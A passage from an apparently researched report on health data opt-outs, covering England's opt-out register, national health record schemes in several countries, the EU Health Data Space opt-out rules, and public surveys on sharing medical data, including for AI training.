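| May 2016 (Type 2) | 1,228,832 | 2.2% |
| July 2018 | 1,602,910 | about 2.7% |
| End of May 2021 | 1,683,420 | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 3,023,282 | 4.97% |
| November 2021 | not given | 5.39% |
| October 2023 | just over 3.3 million | 5.4% |
| November 2024 | 3,619,104 | 5.40% |
| March 2025 | 3.46 million | 5.6% |

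The last two totals are inconsistent, since the later one is lower although its rate is higher. The sources probably differ in whom they count, such as whether they include people no longer registered with a practice. A difference of 100,000 between two sources may therefore not reflect a real change in opt-outs, but the jump in 2021 is far too large to be explained by how people were counted.

The register best records when people opted out. It gained 80,000 people in the almost three years after July 2018, then 1.34 million in a month. Nothing else that happened to health data in England in June 2021 could plausibly explain this jump, so the GP data scheme and the campaign against it almost certainly caused it. The counts are also good evidence that the effect lasted. The scheme was stopped before it collected any data, but the opt-out rate has not fallen back since.

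However, people who remain opted out don't necessarily still object. Someone who opted out in 2021 has to act to opt back in, so inertia keeps that person out of the data just as it keeps others in. Some may have forgotten they opted out.

Opt-outs rose by about 15,000 a month in 2026, roughly one-ninetieth of the increase in June 2021, but this difference is not a reliable measure of how much people minded. In 2021 people thought they had to act by 23 June, and a deadline makes people do what they would otherwise put off. In 2026 there was no deadline, and the NHS said on its page that opting out would not affect the platform. Many of the people most inclined to object had also already opted out.

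The register does not record why people opted out, and Tazare and colleagues did not study their reasons. It also does not show the views of the 95% who stayed in. Researchers can learn those only by asking people, in surveys and in exercises such as the government's sentiment tracker.

### Why people objected

Understanding Patient Data attributes the failure of care.data mainly to poor communication, an unclear opt-out and weak governance. Communication was poor in 2014 and 2021, but hardly anyone objected in 2020 when NHS England began collecting GP records for pandemic planning and research with little direct notice to patients. medConfidential reports that in response almost nobody lodged a Type 1 opt-out, the only kind that applied, and that national opt-outs fell slightly between March 2019 and June 2020. Poor notice is therefore not enough to cause a backlash, at least in an emergency,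 because people cannot resent a lack of notice until they hear about the scheme.

Better communication would not necessarily reduce objections either. Far more patients refused once the Radboud hospital in the Netherlands began asking them directly. Research bodies hope a proposed publicity campaign in England will lower the opt-out rate, but medConfidential expects it to raise the rate. More communication might prevent opt-outs if it is meant to persuade people, but if the aim is to make sure they know they have a choice, a rise in opt-outs could be a sign that it has worked.

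Commercial access is a better-supported explanation for what happened to care.data. The sales to insurers and drug companies became news shortly before the pause, and doubts about who had received data were a key reason for it. But the sales had gone on for years without a public backlash, because few patients knew about them. Companies could also have applied to use the 2021 database, so the two large surges can't show what would have happened to a similar scheme that kept companies out. The events of 2026 are weak evidence about commercial access, since Palantir was running software for the NHS, not buying its records.

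Other critics blamed the default. The security researcher Ross Anderson compared NHS opt-outs to Facebook's, saying "the defaults are wrong, the privacy mechanisms are obscure". Every scheme described here included patients unless they objected, as did the pandemic collection and decades of hospital statistics. Only some of these caused a surge in opt-outs, so the default cannot have been the trigger. It did shape how people protested, because under an opt-in, people who distrusted the 2021 scheme could have ignored it, and no register would have recorded their distrust.

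An opt-out can also work without national controversy. Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analytics for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told MPs that the region's shared record includes GP data and honours opt-outs, and that his organisation spent a long time building public trust first. His account is encouraging but weak evidence, because he was describing his own system and gave no opt-out figures.

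No single company was at the centre of the argument in 2014 or 2021, so distrust of a named firm can't explain those surges. It also doesn't explain the timing of opt-outs from the Federated Data Platform very well, because Palantir was the supplier both in 2023, when 20,000 people opted out, and in 2026, when 60,000 did. Palantir had also worked on the NHS's COVID-19 data store in 2020, under deals that Foxglove challenged, with no visible effect on the register. The difference in 2026 was that Parliament and the press gave Palantir more attention. Distrust of the company was probably a reason for many of that year's opt-outs, but the reaction was far smaller than in 2021.

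An explanation based on the type of record, the purpose and the publicity fits the counts better. More than a million people objected on each of the two occasions when a national body's plan to take GP records for broad purposes became widely known. People seem to regard what they tell their GP as more private than a hospital's waiting list, and most of the platform's work concerns hospitals. The pandemic collection also took GP records, but for a purpose that almost everyone understood. It became controversial only in 2025, when it emerged that researchers had used the data to train an AI model called Foresight. There are too few episodes to test this explanation properly, and it was easy to arrive at after seeing the results.

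### The single patient record

The next national scheme is the single patient record, which the Health Bill would create mainly for use in care. According to Understanding Patient Data, the government announced it alongside other changes, including reforms to the opt-out and to the law on secondary use. Ministers have said that recommendations from public engagement in 2025 will shape the new opt-out.

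At the June 2026 hearing, the Labour MP Jen Craft asked what the government would do differently about privacy this time. Gill replied, "We have not started working on data privacy", though officials had begun drafting some principles. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief technology officer, said the record would need a different technical approach from the Federated Data Platform and careful thought about whether patients should opt in or out. medConfidential suspects the record will be Palantir's platform under a new name. Thompson confirmed that Palantir could bid for the work, while Gill hoped a British company would come forward. Ministers had thus decided to create the record before settling whether patients could refuse it or which uses a refusal would stop.

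## National schemes elsewhere and the European opt-out right

England's opt-out register grew fastest when people learned all at once that a national body planned to take their GP records. Several other countries have set up national health databases or shared records that include everyone who does not object. Some governments wrote to people beforehand while others relied on advertising, and the share who objected ranged from about 2% to 10%. The European Union has passed a law that gives people in all member states a right to opt out from March 2029.

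### Iceland and the Netherlands: few objections but no database

In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed the Health Sector Database Act, which let a private company combine the medical records of the whole population, then about 275,000 people. The licence went to deCODE genetics, which wanted to study the records alongside genetic data and family trees to find the causes of diseases. Patients' records would enter the database unless they objected. They could object using a form that the Act required health institutions to stock, but the scheme gave them no way to remove data already entered. About 20,000 people, or 7% of the population, objected.

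One of the most serious setbacks for Iceland's database, which was never built, was a lawsuit by a teenager, Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir. She had asked officials to keep her dead father's records out of it, and they refused because the Act did not let people object on behalf of dead relatives. In November 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in her favour, holding that she had a personal interest because her father's records could reveal hereditary conditions she might share. The court also found the safeguards inadequate. The company would encrypt identity numbers, but a person's age, home town, occupation and diagnosis could together be enough to identify them, and the Act left too much of the protection to officials and licence terms.

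The ruling pointed to a limit on individual choice of any kind, though it did not depend on whether silence is consent. A record of hereditary illness also describes the patient's relatives, so Ragnhildur's father could not have settled the matter for her, even by signing a form.

The Dutch scheme would have let doctors and pharmacists look up a patient's records in one another's systems, for care rather than research. In November 2008 the health minister wrote to every household and enclosed an objection form. More than 400,000 people, between 2% and 3% of the population, objected. In April 2011 the Senate unanimously rejected the bill that would have made the system compulsory for care providers, largely because of doubts about privacy and security. An association of care providers then took over the system and switched it to opt-in.

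The Dutch government gave much better notice than NHS England did for care.data, and few people objected, yet no senator voted for the bill. A low objection rate is therefore weak evidence of social licence. Senators had spent months examining the system, while most households that got the letter had probably spent a few minutes on it.

### Taiwan: a court requires a right to refuse

Taiwan's national health insurance is compulsory and covers nearly all of its 23 million people. For years the insurance agency supplied researchers with coded claims data, and patients had no right to refuse. In 2012 human rights campaigners asked the agency to stop supplying their data, and it declined. They lost in the administrative courts and then took the case to the Constitutional Court.

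In August 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled partly in their favour. It accepted that researchers could use the data without asking for consent first. But it held that people keep some control over their data after an agency has lawfully collected it, and that a law that gave them no way to stop further use violated their right to privacy. The court also wanted clearer legal rules on storing and sharing the data, and independent supervision. It gave the legislature three years to act. The health ministry then drafted a separate law on managing health insurance data that included a right to refuse.

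Taiwan's court thus treated the opt-out as a limit on what the state may do with data it already holds, and did not claim that patients' silence meant they had agreed. This is close to the most defensible account of England's arrangement, except that England's opt-out rests largely on policy, while the court derived Taiwan's from the constitution.

### Australia: the same record with and without a public row

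Australia's My Health Record is an online summary of a patient's prescriptions, test results and hospital stays. It began in 2012 as an opt-in scheme, and few people joined. In 2016 the government tested an opt-out version in two regions with about a million residents. It wrote to them, and 1.9% opted out.

The government then extended the opt-out to the whole country. People could refuse a record from July 2018 until the end of January 2019, a deadline that ministers had extended twice. This time the Australian Digital Health Agency relied on advertising, doctors and pharmacies instead of writing to everyone. Newspapers and politicians asked whether the police, insurers and employers could see the records. In November 2018 parliament required the police to get a court order for access, barred insurers and employers, and let people delete their records permanently. By the deadline more than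 2.5 million people, 9.9% of those eligible, had opted out.

The national opt-out rate was five times the rate in the trials, although the record was essentially the same. The trial regions may have differed from the rest of the country, but it is hard to believe they differed that much. Publicity is the more likely cause, as it was in England in 2021. The trials accurately measured how many people would opt out of an uncontroversial scheme, so they were a poor guide to the rate once the scheme became controversial.

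The letters in the trial regions do not seem to have prompted many refusals. At the Radboud hospital in the Netherlands, staff asked each patient for a yes or a no, and 11% of those who answered refused. People evidently respond differently when they are asked to decide than when they are told they may object.

My Health Record is mainly for care, but in May 2018 the government published a framework for reusing its data in research and planning. Unless a patient changed a setting, their data would be available for these purposes with identifying details removed. People who worried about research could therefore keep their record and refuse only the reuse, if they knew about the setting. The 9.9% figure counts people who refused the record altogether.

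### Germany's electronic patient record

Germany has the largest of these schemes. Until 14 January 2025, public health insurers created an electronic patient record only for members who applied for one. Since then, they have had to create one for every member who did not object in time after being informed, as *Widerspruchsrechte bei der elektronischen Patientenakte*, a briefing from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD), explains. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) called the change a paradigm shift in its comments on the draft law.

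Insurers contacted their members directly. The AOK group alone was sending letters and emails to 27 million people in 2024, according to AOK-Bundesverband's *Befragung zeigt nach wie vor viel Informationsbedarf beim Thema elektronische Patientenakte* (2024). The federal commissioner later surveyed about 1,500 publicly insured people, and heise online's *Survey by Data Protection Officers* reports that 95% had at least heard of the record. But at least 11% had not received their insurer's letter, and 43% wrongly believed that nobody would have a record until they registered and installed an app. People who believe they will be left out unless they register have not consented by failing to opt out.

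In the same survey, 7% had objected and another 5% intended to. Of those who had objected, 55% gave data protection and security as the decisive reason. Research was probably not the main worry, since about 70% of all respondents were willing to share pseudonymised data for it. In a survey by the consumer federation vzbv (2026), 9% of 1,000 publicly insured people who knew of the record had objected to it or deleted it.

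Official counts suggest that fewer people refused. According to heise online's *Users continue to struggle with the electronic patient record*, about 70 million of some 75 million publicly insured people had a record a year after the launch, so nearly 7% had none. But gematik's *Ein Jahr ePA für alle* (2026), a factsheet from the national digital health agency, puts the total in April 2026 at almost 73 million, including about 300,000 for privately insured people, so only about 3% of the publicly insured had no record. People with strong views about the record may have been more willing to answer surveys about it, or the official total may include records that no longer belong to a current member. No published source explains the gap, so the German refusal rate is best given as between 3% and 9%.

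The record is also a source of data for secondary use. According to Mobil Krankenkasse's *Informationsmaterial nach § 343 Abs.1a SGB V* (2026), a notice that insurers must give their members, the system automatically passes on pseudonymised data from the patient's medication list for purposes that serve the common good. Patients can object to this and still keep their record. They can also stop a particular clinic from seeing it, or hide individual documents. Doctors must point out the right to object before adding information that could lead to stigma, such as a psychiatric diagnosis or an abortion, and they need the patient's explicit consent to add genetic test results.

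These choices are much more detailed than England's, but few Germans can use all of them. The insurers' apps require a digital health identity, and only about 5.1 million people had registered one by April 2026. Everyone else depends on their insurer's ombuds office, which can record an objection to research but cannot hide documents. Critics also doubt that the common good is a narrow enough purpose. MPs from the left-wing party Die Linke complained in a parliamentary question, printed in the Bundesregierung's *Sicherheitsbedenken bei der elektronischen Patientenakte* (2025), that companies too could use the data, for research and for other purposes that the law did not specify.

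### What the refusal rates have in common, and what they don't

| Scheme | Main purpose | How people heard | Share who objected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 1998–2003 | Research by a company | News coverage, forms at health institutions | 7% | Never built |
| Netherlands, 2008–2011 | Care | Letter and form to every household | 2–3% | Senate rejected the bill |
| Australia, 2016 trials | Care | Letters to residents | 1.9% | Led to the national opt-out |
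| Australia, 2018–2019 | Care, with research planned | Advertising, doctors, heavy news coverage | 9.9% | Went ahead under a stricter law |
| Taiwan, before the 2022 ruling | Research with insurance data | No individual notice | No right to object | Court required one |
| Germany, since 2025 | Care, with research by default | Letters and emails from insurers | 3–9% | In use |

The refusal rates in these countries are not a reliable ranking of how much their people mind. Icelanders who objected gave up nothing, whereas Germans and Australians who refused the record also lost any benefit it might have brought to their care, which should have kept refusals down. Iceland's rate is a share of the whole population, while Germany's comes from a vzbv survey only of people who had heard of the record, which leaves out those least likely to have objected. Icelanders also had years to object, while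 most Australians had six months.

The two Australian figures are the only ones that concern the same record in the same country, and the difference between them is larger than most of the differences between countries. A country's opt-out rate may therefore depend more on that year's news than on lasting national attitudes to privacy.

### The United States: reuse without asking

US hospitals can often reuse health records without offering patients a choice. Federal privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) do not apply to health data that counts as "de-identified". To meet this standard, a hospital can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, or it can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and detailed addresses, provided it does not know of a way to identify someone from what remains. It may then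 use the records to train an AI model, or sell them to a company that will. The US category includes some data that Europeans would call pseudonymised, because the hospital may keep the means of linking each record back to the patient.

Patients can ask a hospital not to share their identifiable data, but in most cases the hospital may refuse. Where a hospital offers an opt-out, using it can be hard. In *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out*, an investigation for the news organisation CalMatters, Rosenblat (2026) describes trying to opt out of data sharing at a major hospital that used MyChart, a widely used patient portal. The attempt involved a notary, employees gave wrong information, and the hospital would not honour its own policies. Rosenblat's companion guide, *Patients* (2026), adds that providers often tell people they can opt out without explaining how.

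Patients who refuse can also lose their appointment. Rosenblat interviewed Shira Fischer, a Boston physician who was looking for a speech therapist for her child in 2022. One clinic wanted to record the sessions and use them for training. Fischer did not want videos of her daughter's lisp in an unknown database, but the clinic would not see the child unless she signed, so she went elsewhere. Rosenblat's own gynaecology practice gave her a form marked "Required" that would let Phreesia, a company that runs check-in software, use her health data for marketing. HIPAA generally forbids providers from making treatment depend on consent to such marketing use.

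These individual stories, and the dozens more that CalMatters says Rosenblat heard at clinics around the country, cannot show how common such trouble is. They do show that an opt-in can give patients as little real choice as an opt-out. Fischer was given a consent form, which is supposed to protect patients better than treating silence as consent, but refusing it meant losing the appointment. The hospital's opt-out nominally left patients free to choose but required a notary. Even if a patient completed every step, their data could still end up in a training dataset once the hospital had removed the identifiers.

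### How the European opt-out works

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation requires hospitals, insurers, registries and other holders of health data to supply a person's data for approved secondary uses unless that person opts out. *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the opt-out. They wrote this guideline, which is not legally binding, for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps governments prepare for the regulation.

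Suppose Janet Ross had lived in Belgium, and a company wanted records like hers to train a model that predicts kidney failure. The company would apply for a permit from a health data access body, the national authority that decides who may use the data. Permitted purposes include training AI, research, innovation, policymaking and statistics. Only public bodies may use the data for some purposes, such as public health monitoring and official statistics, but companies can apply to do research. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to make decisions that harm people, such as charging them more for insurance.

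If the company gets its permit, hospitals send the data to the access body, which finishes removing or coding the identifiers. The company then works on the records inside a secure data environment and must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

Janet can opt out at any time without giving a reason, which makes this right much stronger than the general right to object under data protection law. She can also opt back in, and future projects can then use all her data, including what her doctors recorded while she was opted out.

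The legal basis for using Janet's record is the regulation itself, together with ordinary data protection law. Her opt-out is a safeguard within that system, and Misek and colleagues insist that it is not "a form of presumed consent". This is more honest than claiming that she agreed. It also means that the EU has to justify the arrangement by its public benefit, because it cannot treat anyone's silence as consent.

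#### New permits only

An opt-out affects only permits issued after it takes effect. *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), from DG SANTE, the European Commission's health department, gives the example of a person who opts out ten days after an access body issues a permit. That person's data stays in the secure environment. Otherwise the same analysis would give different results before and after the opt-out, and nobody could check whether the researchers had done it correctly.

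That is a good reason to keep a fixed copy of the data for checking results, but a weaker one for letting the company go on using Janet's record in new training runs, since a permit can last up to ten years and the access body can extend it once. The regulation could have allowed a fixed copy for checking while requiring her record to be removed from later work. As it stands, someone who wants to stay out of a project has to opt out before the project gets its permit, and nobody has to tell them that an application is pending.

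#### Anonymous and pseudonymised data

The European right may restrict the use of anonymous data more than England's opt-outs do. Misek and colleagues point out that removing identifiers from a record is itself a use of personal data. On their reading, once a patient has opted out, nobody may anonymise her record to supply it under the EHDS, or count her in a table prepared for an applicant. The opt-out does not cover data that a hospital anonymised earlier or for an unrelated purpose.

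However, the opt-out does not fully cover data that its holder cannot link to a name. A disease registry might hold only coded records, with no key to match them against the list of people who have opted out. DG SANTE explains that the registry does not have to collect names to find these people, because that would mean gathering more personal data to protect their privacy. The registry sends the records to the access body, which removes any objectors it can identify. The data of those it can't identify still goes into the secure environment.

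Misek and colleagues deny that this is a "backdoor". Neither the registry nor the access body could knowingly include an objector, and the regulation forbids researchers to try to identify anyone. But Janet's record would still be used after she asked for it not to be. Under this rule, her refusal may count for less in the datasets that best conceal her identity, which makes sense if she is worried about exposure but much less if she objects to the project.

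#### Exceptions

Member states may pass laws that give access to the data of people who have opted out. Such a law can apply only if all of these conditions are met:

- The applicant is a public body or an EU institution, or is working for one.
- The purpose is public health, policymaking, official statistics, or research for important reasons of public interest.
- The applicant cannot get the data by other means quickly and effectively enough.
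- The applicant explains why it needs the exception.

The access body decides each case and must report how often it allows an exception. A company training a model to sell could not use this route for itself, though a contractor working for a health ministry could. The protection that remains will depend on how broadly each country interprets "important reasons of public interest", which the regulation leaves to national law to define.

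#### Borders, other routes and dates

The opt-out covers only data obtained through the EHDS. A cancer registry that supplies researchers under a national law can continue to do so, unless that law also includes the opt-out. An opt-out made in one country also doesn't apply in another. If Janet also had records from an operation in France, she would need to opt out there too.

The EHDS raises a similar issue to Iceland's court case because it covers the records of people who have died. Misek and colleagues think an opt-out made during life should still hold after death, but they leave the details to national law. Whether a daughter in Ragnhildur's position could object on her own account would therefore probably depend on where she lived.

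The regulation came into force in March 2025, but secondary use under it begins on 26 March 2029. Genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories follow on 26 March 2031.

### What the guideline leaves to member states

Member states have yet to decide much of what will make the right easy or hard to use, including where people opt out, how they prove their identity, whether there is one national register, and at what age children can decide for themselves. They also choose whether people can opt out of some uses but not others. Misek and colleagues suggest that a country could let people refuse by type of data, by the organisation that holds it, or by purpose, but they recommend a few clear options over many.

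Choice by purpose would matter to someone like Janet, who might accept university research but not commercial AI. However, the guideline advises countries to follow the regulation's list of purposes, which treats training algorithms as a form of scientific research. A patient who could refuse only "research" as a whole would have to withhold their data from cancer studies to keep it out of AI training. A country that wanted to offer a separate choice about AI would have to define that choice itself.

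Notice is the weakest part of the design. The regulation does not require anyone to inform patients individually. Access bodies must publish who has received data, for what purpose and with what results, and member states must run awareness campaigns. The guideline recommends several channels, including leaflets in clinics, telephone lines and in-person help. It also suggests opening the opt-out before the first applications arrive, "for example 1 month before", which would be shorter than the six weeks that caused trouble in England in 2021. Even in Germany, where insurers wrote to their members, many people misunderstood what would happen.

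Misek and colleagues are also inconsistent about the purpose of the information. They write that it should be neutral and should not present opting out as undesirable. But they also want access bodies to explain that widespread opting out could slow scientific progress, and they say that the system's success depends on "making secondary use the norm rather than the exception". Both claims may be accurate, but an authority that needs people to stay in has an interest in how it describes opting out, and patients who read a default as advice will already have been influenced to stay in.

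The guideline is stricter about the moment of opting out. A country may ask people why they opted out only after it has registered their choice, and it may not use the register to try to change their minds. People should be able to see whether their opt-out is in force, but they will not be able to see which projects left out their data, and they have no individual right to check that a particular permit respected their choice. This puts a heavy burden on the regulators who supervise the system, given that England's data body once failed for two years to act on patients' objections.

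Organisations had more say in the guideline than patients. The public consultation in November 2025 drew 85 responses, mainly from public bodies, research organisations and companies, with few or none from 11 EU countries, including Italy and Poland. TEHDAS2 has since urged the Commission to help countries agree on when an opt-out takes effect and whether other countries should recognise it. Some governments are already legislating, including Germany's, whose draft law to prepare for the EHDS would also expand data use by insurers and the national research data centre, according to vzbv's *Gesundheitsdaten schützen, Versorgung digital verbessern* (2026).

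### Industry's objection and the reply

While the EU was negotiating the regulation, the drug industry's European federation, EFPIA, argued that opt-outs would leave datasets incomplete and biased. Misek and colleagues largely agree, and expect the effect to be worst in cancer, rare diseases and public health surveillance, where researchers need as many patients as possible.

Refusal rates in other countries suggest that the reduction in sample size alone would usually be tolerable, as it was in the rare-cancer example from Tazare and colleagues. Uneven losses are a bigger worry, and under the EHDS each country will have its own opt-out rate, a complication that England does not have.

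Suppose a disease affects 100 in every 100,000 people in two countries, and people with the disease are twice as likely to opt out as everyone else. If 2% of people opt out in the first country, as in Australia's trials, and 10% in the second, as in Australia's national rollout, the data would show about 98 cases per 100,000 in the first and about 89 in the second. Researchers would find 9% less disease in the second country, although the true rates are the same. If people with the disease opted out at the same rate as everyone else, this false difference would disappear.

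This is a reason to measure who opts out, but a much weaker reason to have no opt-out, because the EU did not introduce the right to improve datasets. The regulation's preamble describes the right as a compromise between researchers' need for representative data and people's control over information they consider especially sensitive. The exceptions also address part of the objection by letting public bodies use the missing records if they can show they need them. The exceptions don't cover companies, so opt-outs would affect EFPIA's members more than a public health agency.

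Supporters also argue that an opt-out protects research by keeping the public's trust, but it has not been enough to save badly protected national datasets. Iceland and the Netherlands both offered an opt-out and still lost their schemes because of weak safeguards, which an opt-out could not fix. Taiwan's case fits the argument better, since its court found the law unconstitutional partly because people had no right to refuse. An opt-out may therefore be necessary to keep a national dataset in some countries.

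By March 2033 the Commission must evaluate how people have used the opt-out and how it has affected public health, research and fundamental rights. By then the system will have run for four years for most data and two years for genetic data.

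## What people say in surveys and citizens' juries

Since July 2025, Understanding Patient Data has polled people across the UK about the use of patient data. The research company Kantar questioned 1,279 adults for the third round in May 2026.

In Understanding Patient Data's *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 40% of respondents said they were comfortable with the use of their own health data, 49% said it depended on the situation, and 11% were not comfortable. The tracker combines the first two groups to report that 89% were comfortable. The 49% would include someone who would let a university study their record but refuse a technology company, so it would be just as accurate to report that 60% did not give a plain yes.

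Support for particular uses was much lower, at 45% for research, 43% for planning services and 35% for developing AI and digital tools. Yet in 2025 the research organisation NatCen and the Office for National Statistics found that 92% of people supported using health data for medical research, a result cited in Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026). Support is unlikely to have halved in a year, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions and the answer options.

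Trust in data security can look higher when a survey doesn't offer "unsure" as an answer. In 2024 NHS England asked people whether they trusted the NHS to keep their data secure, and 83% agreed, but they could only agree or disagree. The tracker asked whether people were confident that the NHS had strong protections, and it also let them answer "unsure". In that survey, 52% were confident and 27% were unsure. About a fifth gave a negative answer in each survey, so many of those who agreed in 2024 probably had no settled view.

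Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. Confidence in data security fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52% in May 2026. Support for the NHS working with research organisations fell from 53% in early 2026 to 47% in May.

### People who think they have opted out

In the tracker, 27% of people thought they had opted out, when the official rate in England was 5.62%. In addition, 36% did not know they could opt out, and 21% were unsure. If these were all answers to a single question, only the remaining 16% knew about the opt-out and had not used it, so only their silence could plausibly count as tacit consent.

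Roughly two-thirds of the people in the tracker who said they had opted out probably had not. Some may have been thinking of a Type 1 opt-out, but medConfidential puts those at only 3.3% of patients in March 2025. Even if nobody had both a Type 1 and a national opt-out, the two together would come to about 9%, a third of the 27% who said they had opted out. The comparison is inexact because the tracker covers the whole UK while the national opt-out covers only England, and some people may have been thinking of a particular study they had refused to join. Germans made a similar mistake in the telephone survey reported in *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism* (2025), where 8.9% said they already had an electronic patient record, when official statistics put the figure at 1%.

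Understanding Patient Data accepts that the gap points to significant confusion, but it also uses the 27% to describe people who opt out. Of this group, 64% were confident in the NHS's protections, compared with 52% of all respondents, and 42% supported using patient data to develop digital tools, compared with 35%. Understanding Patient Data concludes that opting out seems to reflect "informed caution" more than opposition.

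The survey cannot show whether people who have really opted out trust the NHS's protections. Of every 100 people who say they have opted out, 64 are confident in those protections, but even on a generous assumption only 33 have really opted out. The 64 could include all 33 of them and 31 of the others, or none of them and 64 of the other 67.

This group also appears to differ from the people on the register. Women were less likely than men to say they had opted out, but official figures show that more women have done so (6.4% against 5.0%). More surprisingly, 41% of people who were comfortable with the use of their data said they had opted out. This must refer to the 40% of respondents who gave a plain yes, because 41% of the wider 89% would be more than the 27% of all respondents who said they had opted out. People who gave a plain yes therefore account for about 16 of the 27 percentage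 points, and the remaining 60% of respondents account for the other 11. Fewer than one in five of these other respondents said they had opted out, which is less than half the rate among people who gave a plain yes.

The number of people who reported opting out is hard to believe. Many may have misunderstood the question, perhaps because they had made some other choice about their data in the NHS App. Others may tend to say yes to any survey question, which would explain why those who reported opting out also reported more awareness, confidence and support. A future survey could check by asking people to look up their opt-out status before they answer.

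If the survey answers are taken at face value, about 18% of adults wrongly believe that they have kept their records out of research and planning. Their not opting out can't be taken as consent, because they think they have already refused. Even if half of these answers were careless, the people with this false belief would still outnumber those on the opt-out register.

### Stated reactions to news about Palantir

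Respondents to the tracker also said whether they remembered news stories on three subjects. Those who did said how the stories had affected their support for using patient data and how likely they were to opt out or stay opted out.

| Subject of the stories | Remembered them | More supportive | Less supportive | More likely to opt out | Less likely to opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single patient record | 40% | 51% | 17% | 30% | 37% |
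| UK Biobank | 31% | 43% | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Palantir | 33% | 35% | 33% | 41% | 29% |

The stories about Palantir, which supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform, had almost no net effect on stated support, but they made people say they were more likely to opt out. These results are compatible because someone can approve of medical research and still object to Palantir. However, opting out does not currently keep a record off the platform.

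However, people are poor judges of what has changed their minds. UK Biobank is a research database built from half a million volunteers. The stories about it included reports that someone had offered participants' data for sale in China, and it is hard to see why this would make 43% of people more supportive. Many probably gave their general opinion of research with patient data instead of saying how the stories had affected it. Answering this way should affect the results for all three subjects, so the differences between them are more informative than the percentages themselves, although a different set of people remembered each subject.

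Stated intentions to opt out also far exceeded actual opt-outs. A third of respondents remembered the Palantir stories, and those who also said they were more likely to opt out made up about 14% of the sample. In England that would be more than six million adults, but the national register gained only about 60,000 people over four months that spring and summer. Some of the 14% meant only that they would stay opted out, and others may have intended to opt out but never did. Among those who had not opted out, the share who were unsure whether they ever would rose from 38% in July 2025 to 49% in May 2026.

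### Surveys on training AI

The tracker asked about AI and digital tools together, and few surveys so far have asked specifically about building AI from medical records. One, carried out in South Korea and reported in *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* (2025), asked people whether they would provide personal data to third parties for future health AI. It found that 72.8% were willing to provide their medical records and 64.1% their genetic data. But respondents could take "provide" to mean that someone would ask them first, so these answers are weak evidence of support for using records without asking.

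*Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* (2025) reports a US survey of 199 people. Of these, 64.3% were comfortable with the use of their medical information to build AI tools, 91% wanted to be notified of it, and 83.4% thought they should be compensated. The sample does not represent the US public. At least 55.3% of participants were comfortable with this use and also wanted notice (64.3 + 91 − 100), which is at least 86% of those who were comfortable.

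Surveys usually ask about hypothetical requests. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, gave 205 Swiss residents a real decision, though not about health records. Participants questioned a chatbot about upcoming referendums, then chose whether to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source AI model. Some saw a label summarising where the data came from and how the project protected it, and some got a dashboard for limiting how, and for how long, the project could use their conversations. Overall, 91.7% of participants donated, and neither the label nor the dashboard made a detectable difference. But people who had the dashboard used it to set restrictions that a yes-or-no question would have missed. The project was non-commercial and the participants had already volunteered for a study, so a company asking for hospital records should expect a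 lower rate.

A choice experiment measures how much such conditions matter to people by making them trade one against another. In *Public preferences for health data sharing governance* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 1,481 Chinese adults each chose their preferred options from five sets of hypothetical data-sharing schemes. The schemes differed in who held the data, what it would be used for, how people's rights were protected, any reward for sharing, and how sensitive the data was. Comparing how often people chose schemes with and without a feature shows how much that feature adds to a scheme's appeal.

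The sensitivity of the data had the largest effect and changed what people wanted from the rest of the scheme. For general health data, they preferred that a neutral, government-affiliated body hold it, and health points as a reward made sharing more attractive. For sensitive data, they preferred a public hospital and strong rights, and health points made sharing less attractive. Li and colleagues asked about data sharing in general, not AI training. Their method also shows only which schemes people prefer, and people may still object to the scheme they pick.

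Some surveys about medical AI cover its use in people's own care, so they are only limited evidence of what people think about training AI on their data. University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* reports one such US national survey, from November 2025, in which 54% wanted to give permission each time a clinician used AI for purposes such as diagnosing them or choosing their treatment. Another 32% only wanted to be told, and 14% wanted neither. A patient might insist on being asked before a model reads her scan but not mind that her old scans helped to train it.

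Surveys can also suggest worries that people didn't already have. The tracker gave people a list of concerns, and 44% picked access by the wrong people. In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what people raised without prompting in 6,514 Reddit discussions of these issues. Human oversight was the main subject of 31.6% and safety of 29.4%. Model training came up in 13.1%, and data sharing with third parties in only about 0.5%. The discussions came from medical forums, where many posters are clinicians. Still, people there seem to worry much more about what AI might do to patients than about where its training data came from.

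### Willing to share, but wanting to be asked

Many people are willing to share their data but want to be asked first. *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* cites a survey in which 79% of Germans were willing to share anonymised data for research, and another in which people preferred opt-in to opt-out by 88% to 12%. Supporters and opponents of opt-outs can therefore each quote a survey in their favour. In the Adelaide trial, about a quarter of parents supported linking their babies' records but wanted the researchers to get permission first.

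Findings differ on which rule people prefer. *Survey of attitudes in a Danish public towards reuse of health data* (2024) lists a review of British and Irish research, a choice experiment in northern Europe and a German survey that all found a preference for opt-out, but contrasts them with single-country studies from Sweden and elsewhere. After a choice experiment in 12 European countries, Biasiotto and colleagues concluded that using data without consent would require "weighty and exceptional reasons".

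Some of this disagreement probably arises because the studies covered different uses of data and different groups of people. In the British interviews reported in *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (2025), people supported an opt-out for training AI to predict strokes if the research was transparent and they had enough opportunity to refuse. Most of them had had a stroke or mini-stroke, or knew someone who had. In *Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Derive Social Determinants of Health Data* (2025), Canadians considered a more intrusive use, in which AI would search medical records for facts about patients' social circumstances. Many wanted fully informed consent, and most of those who did described an opt-in.

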